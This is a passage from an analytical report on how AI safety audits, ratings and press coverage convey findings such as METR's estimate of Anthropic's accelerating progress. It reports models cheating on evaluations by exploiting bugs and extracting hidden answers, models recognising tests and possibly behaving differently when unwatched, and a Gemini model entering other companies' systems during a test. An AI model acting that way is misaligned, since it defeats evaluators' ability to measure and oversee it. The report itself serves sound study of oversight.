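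AI evaluators have no comparable duty, and it would be harder to define one. An auditor can check whether a payment was legal, but a developer may break no rule by leaving a dangerous weakness in place. The official who receives the report may lack the expertise to judge it or the power to order a repair. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full November report, but a subpoena would depend on politics and could take too long to address the problem. A workable rule would name the receiving agency in the audit contract and define in advance what counts as urgent, such as a known way for agents to escape control.

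### Protection for people who report problems

Each of these steps depends on someone being willing to say that the previous one failed. The law gives evaluators who do so less protection than it gives some of the developer's own staff. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but it does not clearly cover people who work for an outside evaluator. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. An evaluator that accepts no fee, such as METR, might still have to argue that it is a contractor or supplier.

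Whistleblower laws mainly protect people from losing their jobs or being sued, and a court would struggle to establish why a developer never invited an evaluator back. A safe harbour in the audit contract should therefore guarantee access until the evaluator has retested its serious findings. It should also cover individual team members who report a grave danger to the named agency, even if the evaluator's managers would rather avoid a conflict with the developer.

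## What journalists and civil society do with the findings

Most people learn what an evaluator found from a news story, a newsletter or a safety rating. The people who write these can relay the findings, question omissions, hold a developer to its earlier promises, or uncover facts that no audit disclosed. Many of them covered METR's November assessment of Anthropic within days, so it shows how well they relay findings and question omissions.

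### How the headline changed

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but it limited this central claim to well-specified tasks and called the estimate highly uncertain. In the first sentence of *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without mentioning the kind of task. Scripps News added "reportedly" to the headline of its copy, but that word doesn't tell readers what METR was unsure about.

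The phrase "amid slowdown calls" suggests that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what its chief executive had asked for. Amodei made his call on 12 September 2026, but the acceleration METR measured began in October 2025, so about eleven of its twelve months came before the call. Reporters can fairly ask Anthropic whether it has slowed down since, but they can't tell from METR's figures.

Reuters' *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026) named the cause in its headline, although METR's figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. Reuters also quoted METR as saying the true acceleration might be closer to 1.5 or 2.5 times the earlier rate, but METR's published text gives 1.3 or 3. Reuters may have worked from an earlier draft. CNA's version of the Reuters story, published under the same headline, included the estimate that AI accounted for perhaps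 80% of the acceleration and warned that this was uncertain.

Infobae (2026) accused Anthropic in its headline of not having put the brakes on AI, but the article itself was unusually careful and included caveats that the headline left out. It explained that the benchmark measures tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement. It also reported METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster.

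The finding about bottlenecks lost its caveats most easily. METR had only failed to find a serious bottleneck and warned that it might be missing some, but in the AP story as ETV Bharat carried it, researchers "found there were no 'bottlenecks'" holding Anthropic back. ETV Bharat also embedded METR's posts on X, including the one with the warning, so an attentive reader could notice the difference. Evaluators can protect themselves a little against loose paraphrases by posting a short summary that includes the caveats.

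Outlets also differed in how they reported the staff members' claim that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Reuters reported that METR considered such figures unreliable. Infobae explained that staff had put little effort into answering informal polls, and that a gain in one person's productivity does not speed up the whole company by as much. The Indian Express repeated the number without a caveat.

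Lack of space does not explain the omissions, because *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a post that takes about two minutes to read, covers the redactions, the wide range of results from different methods, the lower figure when other developers' models are included, and the doubt about whether the results apply to messier work. The table also includes two longer commentaries, one by thezvi and one by the technology writer Ramez Naam, *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

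| Outlet or author | Uncertainty about the speed-up | Redactions | Limits of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, as carried by ETV Bharat | No range | Yes, with Anthropic's reasons | Yes; the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks |
| Reuters | A range, but narrower than METR's published one | No | Only in a quotation that mentions well-specified tasks |
| Infobae | METR's range and the confidence interval | Yes, with their effect on readers | Yes, including reasons the figure could be too low |
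| The Indian Express | The confidence interval | Yes, with criticism of them | No |
| Lorica | The range across methods | Yes | Yes |
| thezvi | METR's range and the confidence interval | Yes, at length | Mainly in quotations from METR |
| Naam | The 1.9 estimate alone | Yes, with strong criticism | Yes, as his main argument |

### Asking what is missing

The Reuters story did not mention Anthropic's redactions. The AP published its story before Anthropic commented, and later added McCandlish's defence of the redactions.

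Fewer writers mentioned the evidence METR never saw. The Indian Express quoted METR's admission that Anthropic had denied a small number of its data requests. thezvi noted that the staff interviews had a predefined scope and excluded particularly sensitive topics. These details help readers decide how far to trust conclusions such as the one about bottlenecks.

Other writers compared what Anthropic had told different audiences. The AP reported METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Brinsa focused mainly on the difference between the public and private versions of that report, and treated the acceleration itself as already known because Amodei had warned about it before.

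### An alarmed reading and a sceptical one

thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, less than a year away. He accepted that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. But the extrapolation goes well beyond METR's evidence. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers, and a doubling in pace achieved that way doesn't tell us when AI could replace them.

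thezvi also inferred that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. But METR had called much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, so outsiders should not assume that all of it pointed the same way. His account does include one good reason to take METR's estimate seriously: METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. An evaluator is less likely to have talked itself into a result that surprised it.

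Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the company's figure upwards, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

This is strong evidence against reading benchmark scores as a measure of useful work, but weaker evidence against METR's main finding. Models could be far worse at real tasks than at test questions and still be improving twice as fast as before. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, which has published less such data than OpenAI.

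Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out only one such input, training compute. More staff or more experiments could have contributed, though probably not much if METR's 80% guess is close to right.

The two writers expect very different futures, but both wanted to see more of the evidence. thezvi accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. The withheld data might have settled part of their disagreement.

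### The AI Safety Index

Journalists usually cover one audit at a time. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares developers twice a year. It says it wants the project to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Institute staff collected public evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every category. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The earlier scores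 in the table come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025).

| Company | July 2026 grade | July 2026 score | July 2025 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | Yes |
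| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | Not graded | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |

The indicators changed between the two editions, so small differences in scores mean little. Still, the best score hardly moved in a year when the companies' models improved a great deal. xAI's score fell by almost half, and for the first time since the Index began, the company did not return the survey.

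The Index is most useful as a record of promises. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop development unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding and reported the grades second. That was sensible, because anyone can check whether a pledge has changed by comparing two versions of a document, whereas a C+ depends on the graders' judgement.

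Mistral, which came last, told Axios that its customers can adapt its open models and build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection is partly fair for indicators such as whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models, and all scored higher.

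Journalists can misreport even a simple ranking. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, an AFP story in The Straits Times, placed DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their actual positions. The same article had correctly put xAI seventh and DeepSeek just behind it, so readers could have spotted the mistake without opening the Index.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

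In December 2025, SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%. This figure is useful for rebutting the excuse that the criteria are impossible to meet. The gap between this combined score and the median was widest in governance, at 75% compared with 20%. Seven of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

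Stelling and colleagues also found that developers had weakened some commitments without a clear justification. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, and several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores. A reader who disagrees with a score can see why SaferAI gave it. The Future of Life Institute also publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

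The Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its category on safety frameworks and draws on SaferAI's evidence, so the two ratings are not independent confirmation of each other, although the Index's own reviewers assign its grades. The results can also sound very different. The Index gave Anthropic a B- for its framework and SaferAI gave it 34%, and each was the highest mark any company received. Anthropic had rewritten its framework between the two ratings, but much of the contrast probably comes from the different standards used.

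### What outsiders cannot rate

A rating based on public documents can show that a policy is missing, vague or weaker than last year's, but not whether staff follow it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It did not try to assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because they rarely disclose enough. SaferAI also warns that written commitments may not reflect practice. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), eWeek told its business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

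When a company says little, outsiders also struggle to tell poor safety from poor disclosure. A secretive developer with good internal controls could score below a more open one with bad controls. Such scoring gives companies a reason to publish more, which is partly its purpose, but a low grade does not show that a company's models are more dangerous than a competitor's.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a rating can miss. In March, METR found a monitoring flaw there that no public document would have revealed. The Index listed "solid evaluations" of autonomous research among Anthropic's strengths, but less than a month before the institute stopped collecting evidence, METR had published its view that Anthropic's case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Both judgements are defensible, since the Index compared Anthropic with eight other companies while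 METR examined one argument closely. But a customer who saw only the Index would have had no reason to ask about that argument.

### Facts that no audit disclosed

In September 2026, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. A reporter who hears about such an incident from a source can ask the developer to confirm or deny it and can publish without the developer's permission, whereas an evaluator bound by a non-disclosure agreement might not be allowed to mention it.

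Reporters also cover subjects that evaluators are rarely invited to examine. The Washington Post first reported a possible link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. When Bloomberg pressed Amodei, the head of the company, he admitted that he did not know how the system had been used, but said that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The reporting did not establish what part, if any, the model played. The Index's reviewers then took the reported link into account when they criticised Anthropic's military work.

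In October, Reuters also revealed the control that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking over the publication of audit results. Evaluators who were still negotiating had good reason not to publish the companies' demands themselves.

Disclosure through the press depends on someone deciding to talk, and on a newsroom with the time and expertise to check what they say. Unlike an auditor, a reporter cannot demand a complete set of records. A year without a damaging story about a developer is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

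### Complaints about broken commitments

Campaigners can sometimes find a possible breach by comparing dates. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, released by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking a pledge it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish details of the model's safety testing until weeks later. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments. Anyone could establish the delay without inside access, so the two sides could argue about what the pledge required.

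In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law.

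This case shows why SaferAI's complaint about vague wording matters. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53. A developer that makes an ambiguous promise can later choose the more convenient interpretation. An auditor could help by checking how staff had understood the wording before the release, when they had less reason to defend the company's decision.

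Watchdogs cannot enforce SB 53 themselves, because only California's attorney general can seek penalties under it. They can still save officials work by filing a complaint that sets out what the company promised, the relevant dates and the company's explanation. Journalists should report such a complaint as an accusation until a regulator or court has examined it.

### Exaggeration, access and money

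Neither the AP nor Reuters quoted an independent expert on METR's November findings. Both published on the day the report came out, and the sharper criticism came from specialists who wrote afterwards. The evaluator could bring some of that criticism into the first stories by giving reporters the report under embargo several days early, so that they could consult a statistician or a rival evaluator before publishing.

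The embargo's terms must allow this. In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration gave selected reporters early details of its plans to regulate e-cigarettes on condition that they not seek outside comment first, as Scientific American later reported. The evaluator should also choose whom to brief, since a developer would be tempted to leave out its critics. If figures change after the briefing, the evaluator should send every reporter a list of the changes. That would prevent a discrepancy like the one in Reuters' range, if an early draft caused it.

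Reporters who cover AI companies depend on them for interviews and early access to new models. They face a milder version of the evaluators' problem, because a company can stop returning a critical reporter's calls. The AP handled this well in November by publishing without Anthropic's comment and adding it later, so the company couldn't delay the story by staying silent. Reporters can also get information without a company's goodwill from former employees, court filings and documents for investors.

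Raters and evaluators have their own interests. In early 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and low grades help make the case for it. One indicator in the Index is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Axios pointed out that several share its serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute could show how much this affects the grades by publishing the scores without those two indicators and by adding reviewers who are less worried.

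Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He may be right, but he has an obvious interest in saying so, and four of the nine companies did not answer the survey.

Critics of safety ratings have interests too. In September, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the debate over AI safety was obscuring failures in how companies build and deploy powerful systems (International Business Times, *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Mistral competes with the companies he was criticising and had come last in the Index two months earlier. Neither fact makes him wrong, but readers need both to weigh what he says. The AP provided this kind of context in November, when it reported how METR is funded and what it receives from the companies it evaluates.

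## Explaining the results to people who are not specialists

Some of the mistakes in the November coverage came from haste, but audit results are also hard to explain plainly. A figure can depend on a scoring rule that the headline leaves out, and a reassuring conclusion may mean only that the evaluators looked for a problem and did not find one.

### The time horizon and its scoring rule

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, compares AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR has skilled professionals do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted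 chance of success is 50%.

In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR (2026) counted exploiting bugs in the test and using methods the task did not allow as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

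Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded without cheating, so the estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would always have succeeded without it. Leaving out those attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removed the data METR needed most, which came from several of the longest tasks.

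METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, and that it could not fully automate AI research. Most readers would learn more from that conclusion than from any of the figures. A journalist who prints one of the figures should give the scoring rule in the same sentence.

Estimates of long time horizons are uncertain even when a model does not cheat. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that could show the model's upper limit.

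### How people misread the time horizon

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take humans, though many people think they measure how long an AI can work without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects this in a list of common questions, and notes that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The confusion is understandable, because developers also advertise running times. In late 2025, Anthropic said Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, which measures how long the model kept going but indicates very little about how hard the task was.

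Another mistake is to think that the model can reliably do any task up to that length. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's 80% version of the graph looks much less alarming. The 50% is also an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on any one task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again after a failure would therefore often not help.

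The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need much longer than someone who already knows the code. An AI with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day, especially if the work involves other people or has no clear measure of success.

A model does not become twice as good when its time horizon doubles. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. A model whose time horizon grows from one hour to two might only have raised its success rate on two-hour tasks from 35% to 50%. That improvement could be very useful, but few people would call the model twice as good.

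METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

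Models did worse when the task required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a story in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the same summary quotes METR as rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal's introduction says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Someone who read only one of these accounts could misjudge how close the models are to the bar.

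OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is close to a 50% success rate at a few hours instead of a working week, but the two figures don't contradict each other because they come from different tasks and different ways of estimating human time. An average time horizon also hides differences between types of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

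### What "twice as fast" refers to

METR compared two rates when it found that Anthropic's test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Thomas's *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* explains this to French readers with invented scores. If an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the rate has doubled. This does not mean that the models are twice as capable or that Anthropic will release them twice as often.

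The index also needs some explanation, because a point on its scale has no everyday meaning. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose index Anthropic adapted, points out that a single test can only compare models in the middle of its range. Bad and terrible models both score 0%, and good and excellent models both score 100%. An index includes tests of different difficulty, so it can track progress for longer.

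For example, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. With Thomas's invented scores, the slower rate would give three doublings in a year, making the time horizon 8 times as long, while the faster rate would give six, making it 64 times as long. Anthropic's index may not follow this rule, but the example shows how the same acceleration could appear as "twice as fast" in one headline and far more dramatic in another.

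The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is easier to understand in months. If METR chose the right method, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 18 to 34 months at its earlier pace. After allowing for other evidence too, METR judged that the true acceleration could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, which gives a range of about 16 to 36 months. This broader range is the better one to give the public, although it looks less scientific.

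People also need to know what kind of progress the index measures. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry and found it in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models very effectively on problems in these fields because a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may have sped up much less in work that is harder to check.

Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without any AI. METR instead compared Anthropic's recent progress with an earlier period in which staff already used AI. The staff were also describing their own work, not the company's overall progress.

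Even if AI makes some work 12 times faster, the whole job speeds up by less. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and waiting for results. If AI makes only the coding 12 times faster, the same work takes about 54% of the week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. If everyone in the company then waits for the same computers, the company gains even less.

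Other surveys and measurements show similar gaps. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) notes that this does not mean 8 times as much research. He calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

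A reporter can avoid most of this confusion by asking what has doubled and since when. If the answer is "productivity", the reporter should also ask who measured it.

### How much a clean test result can show

Evaluators often report that they found no sign of a dangerous behaviour. How reassuring this is depends on how many times they looked, and statisticians can work it out with a simple method called the rule of three.

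Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases, and evaluators run n independent trials. In each trial, the chance that the model behaves well is 1 − p, so the chance that it behaves well every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or **p ≈ 3/n**. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the evaluators would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

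After 100 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. After 30,000, it is about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, which may still be too high for a popular product. If people use the model a million times a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a day, and even one would be too many if it could kill many people.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If evaluators write ten requests and reword each one ten times, they have run 100 trials, but the model may treat all the versions of a request alike. If it does, the evaluators have learned little more than they would from ten trials, after which the failure rate could still be about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small numbers of trials.) The rule further assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, but attackers keep looking for the request that works.

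More seriously, the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Three researchers reported in METR's *Notes* on 16 November that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because something in the environment looks fake. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

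Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean trials are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the upper limit rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the trials set no upper limit, and more trials of the same kind would not help. Evaluators usually don't know what share of the tests a model has recognised.

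Clean results can still be informative alongside other evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Researchers can support such a claim by examining what models do when they misbehave and counting how often they misbehave.

For a lay reader, an evaluator could put the result of 30,000 clean trials like this:

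> We tried 30,000 times to make the model do this, and it never did. In situations like our tests, it probably does so less than once in 10,000 attempts. We do not know whether it behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

### What readers understand by "low risk"

Evaluators often call a risk "low" or "very low" without giving a number. The best evidence on how people read such words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. For example, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means 10% or less.

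Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words for likelihood conveyed. The answers varied widely and often fell outside the official ranges, even when the volunteers could look up the definitions. Volunteers did better when the sentence included the numerical range next to the word.

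*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages. People again tended to read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and putting numbers beside the words again helped. If the same is true of AI audits, a reader who is told that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" may think it is much more likely than the evaluator meant. Other readers may take the same words to mean that it cannot happen.

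"Low risk" is even less clear than "unlikely", because risk depends on both how likely something is and how bad it would be. The period of time also matters, since a 1% chance of a disaster each year adds up to almost 10% over ten years. And a risk can be low compared with last year's model, with other developers' models, or with what society should accept.

A number in the same sentence as a risk judgment may not help readers understand the judgment. In its summary of a test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement" and gave a time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes. The range reflects METR's uncertainty about the model's abilities. Someone unfamiliar with time horizons could easily think METR had also measured the risk, but METR had judged it, partly from those abilities.

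### The expectation gap in financial auditing

Financial auditors have struggled for decades with readers who expect more from an audit than it provides, a problem they call the expectation gap. A clean opinion means that the auditor has reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether through fraud or error. The auditor checks samples, so some mistakes can remain. But many people think a clean opinion means that the auditor checked everything, found no fraud and considers the company a safe investment.

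*An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (Porter, 1993) surveyed auditors and members of the public in New Zealand about the gap between what people expect of auditors and what they think auditors do. About 34% of the gap came from unreasonable expectations, such as wanting auditors to guarantee that accounts are completely accurate. Another 16% came from auditors not doing what the rules already required. The remaining 50% came from reasonable expectations that the rules did not require auditors to meet.

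The exact percentages may not apply to AI, but it is useful to distinguish unreasonable expectations from careless work and weak rules. A better explanation can correct unreasonable expectations, such as the belief that an audited model can never cause harm, but it can't make up for the other two. If people expect an evaluator to have tested the safeguards that the developer relies on, and the evaluator only read a description of them, the public may be right and the audit too narrow.

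Some readers will not see the explanation. *Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report* (Gray, Turner and colleagues, 2011) drew on discussions with bankers, analysts and other users of company accounts. It found that they valued the audit but did not read the whole auditor's report. AI evaluators should expect the same and put any limitation that could change a reader's mind next to the conclusion.

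### Ways to explain results better

**Putting numbers beside words** is the method with the best evidence, at least for probabilities. It is harder to do for an AI catastrophe, because nobody can reliably calculate its probability. An evaluator could still ask each member of its team for a private estimate and publish the range, for example "very unlikely (our estimates for the next six months ranged from 0.1% to 2%)". This would also reveal disagreements that a single phrase hides. The evaluator would have to make clear that the numbers are opinions, since many readers would otherwise assume that someone had measured them.

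Grades are easy to remember and compare, which is why the AI Safety Index uses letters. But people tend to treat a grade for effort as a grade for safety. An AI Assurance Level describes how thorough the audit was, and a reader could mistake a high level for a good result. Grades suit narrow questions with a published standard, such as whether a developer has carried out last year's recommendations.

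**Standard templates** make omissions easier to notice. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) developed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, with advice from experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers who follow STREAM explain which threat a test represents, how they designed and scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how well people did on comparable tasks, and how the results affected their conclusions. The standard includes a three-page template.

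STREAM mainly helps specialists. Someone with no background in biology will not know whether a model's score is worrying, even if every box in the template is filled in. But a journalist could use the template as a list of questions, starting with any boxes left empty. The comparison with people is especially helpful to outsiders, because a model's score of 60% means little until you know whether experts score 30% or 90%.

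A template can also work for the general public if it is short enough. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009), in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, tested a one-page table that showed how well a medicine worked and how often it had side effects. When asked to choose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of the people who saw the table chose the better one, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertising material. AI evaluators cannot copy the table directly, because drug companies can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not. But they could use the same few rows in every public summary:

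- What the evaluator examined, and for how long
- What it found
- How sure it is
- What it could not examine
- What the developer removed

Layered summaries let readers stop when they have learned enough. The first layer might be two or three sentences, the second a page in plain language, and the third the public report with its methods. The danger is that caveats appear only in the longer layers. METR's updated review of Anthropic's February report had this weakness because it put the correction of the staff survey in a footnote and an appendix. A shorter layer can omit details but should not lead readers to a different conclusion.

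**Plain statements of what was not examined** take little effort to write, and evaluators can add them to any of the other formats. SecureBio's account of its work on Astra is a good example. SecureBio disclosed that it had received one business day less than OpenAI had agreed to, and that it had reduced the scope of the assessment. Readers can see why this matters without understanding biology. METR also warns on its time horizon page that the page does not cover all the most capable models. A copy of the page from August lists three recent models with no measurement, including GPT-5.5.

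An evaluator cannot list everything it did not examine, so it should name the gaps that readers are most likely to overlook. If it tested a model but not the monitoring meant to catch the model's mistakes, it should say so in the first paragraph. A general disclaimer that "no evaluation can rule out all risks" is of little use, because it applies equally to a four-day test and a four-month audit.

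Evaluators could also test whether people understand a summary before publishing it. In the EU, drug companies must consult patients about the leaflet that comes with a medicine, to make sure it is clear and easy to use. An evaluator could show a draft to twenty people outside the field and ask them what the evaluator found, how sure it was, and whether they now believe the model is safe. If many give answers the evidence does not support, the evaluator should rewrite the draft.

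### METR's November finding in plain language

For a specialist, METR's main finding about Anthropic might look like this in condensed form:

Since October 2025, AECI has grown about 1.9 times as fast as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. For well-specified tasks, the overall estimate is about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times that rate. Perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, but that share is highly uncertain.

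A version for everyone else could read:

> Anthropic's AI models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they were before October 2025. METR, an outside group that examined the company's private data, is not sure of the exact figure, and the pace may have risen by only about 30% or may have tripled. The estimate applies to tasks with clear goals, such as many coding problems, and METR is less sure about work that requires judgement. METR thinks the main reason is that Anthropic uses its own AI to help build new models, but it could not measure this effect precisely. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public report, so outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the models are.

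| Lost in the plain version | Why it could matter |
|---|---|
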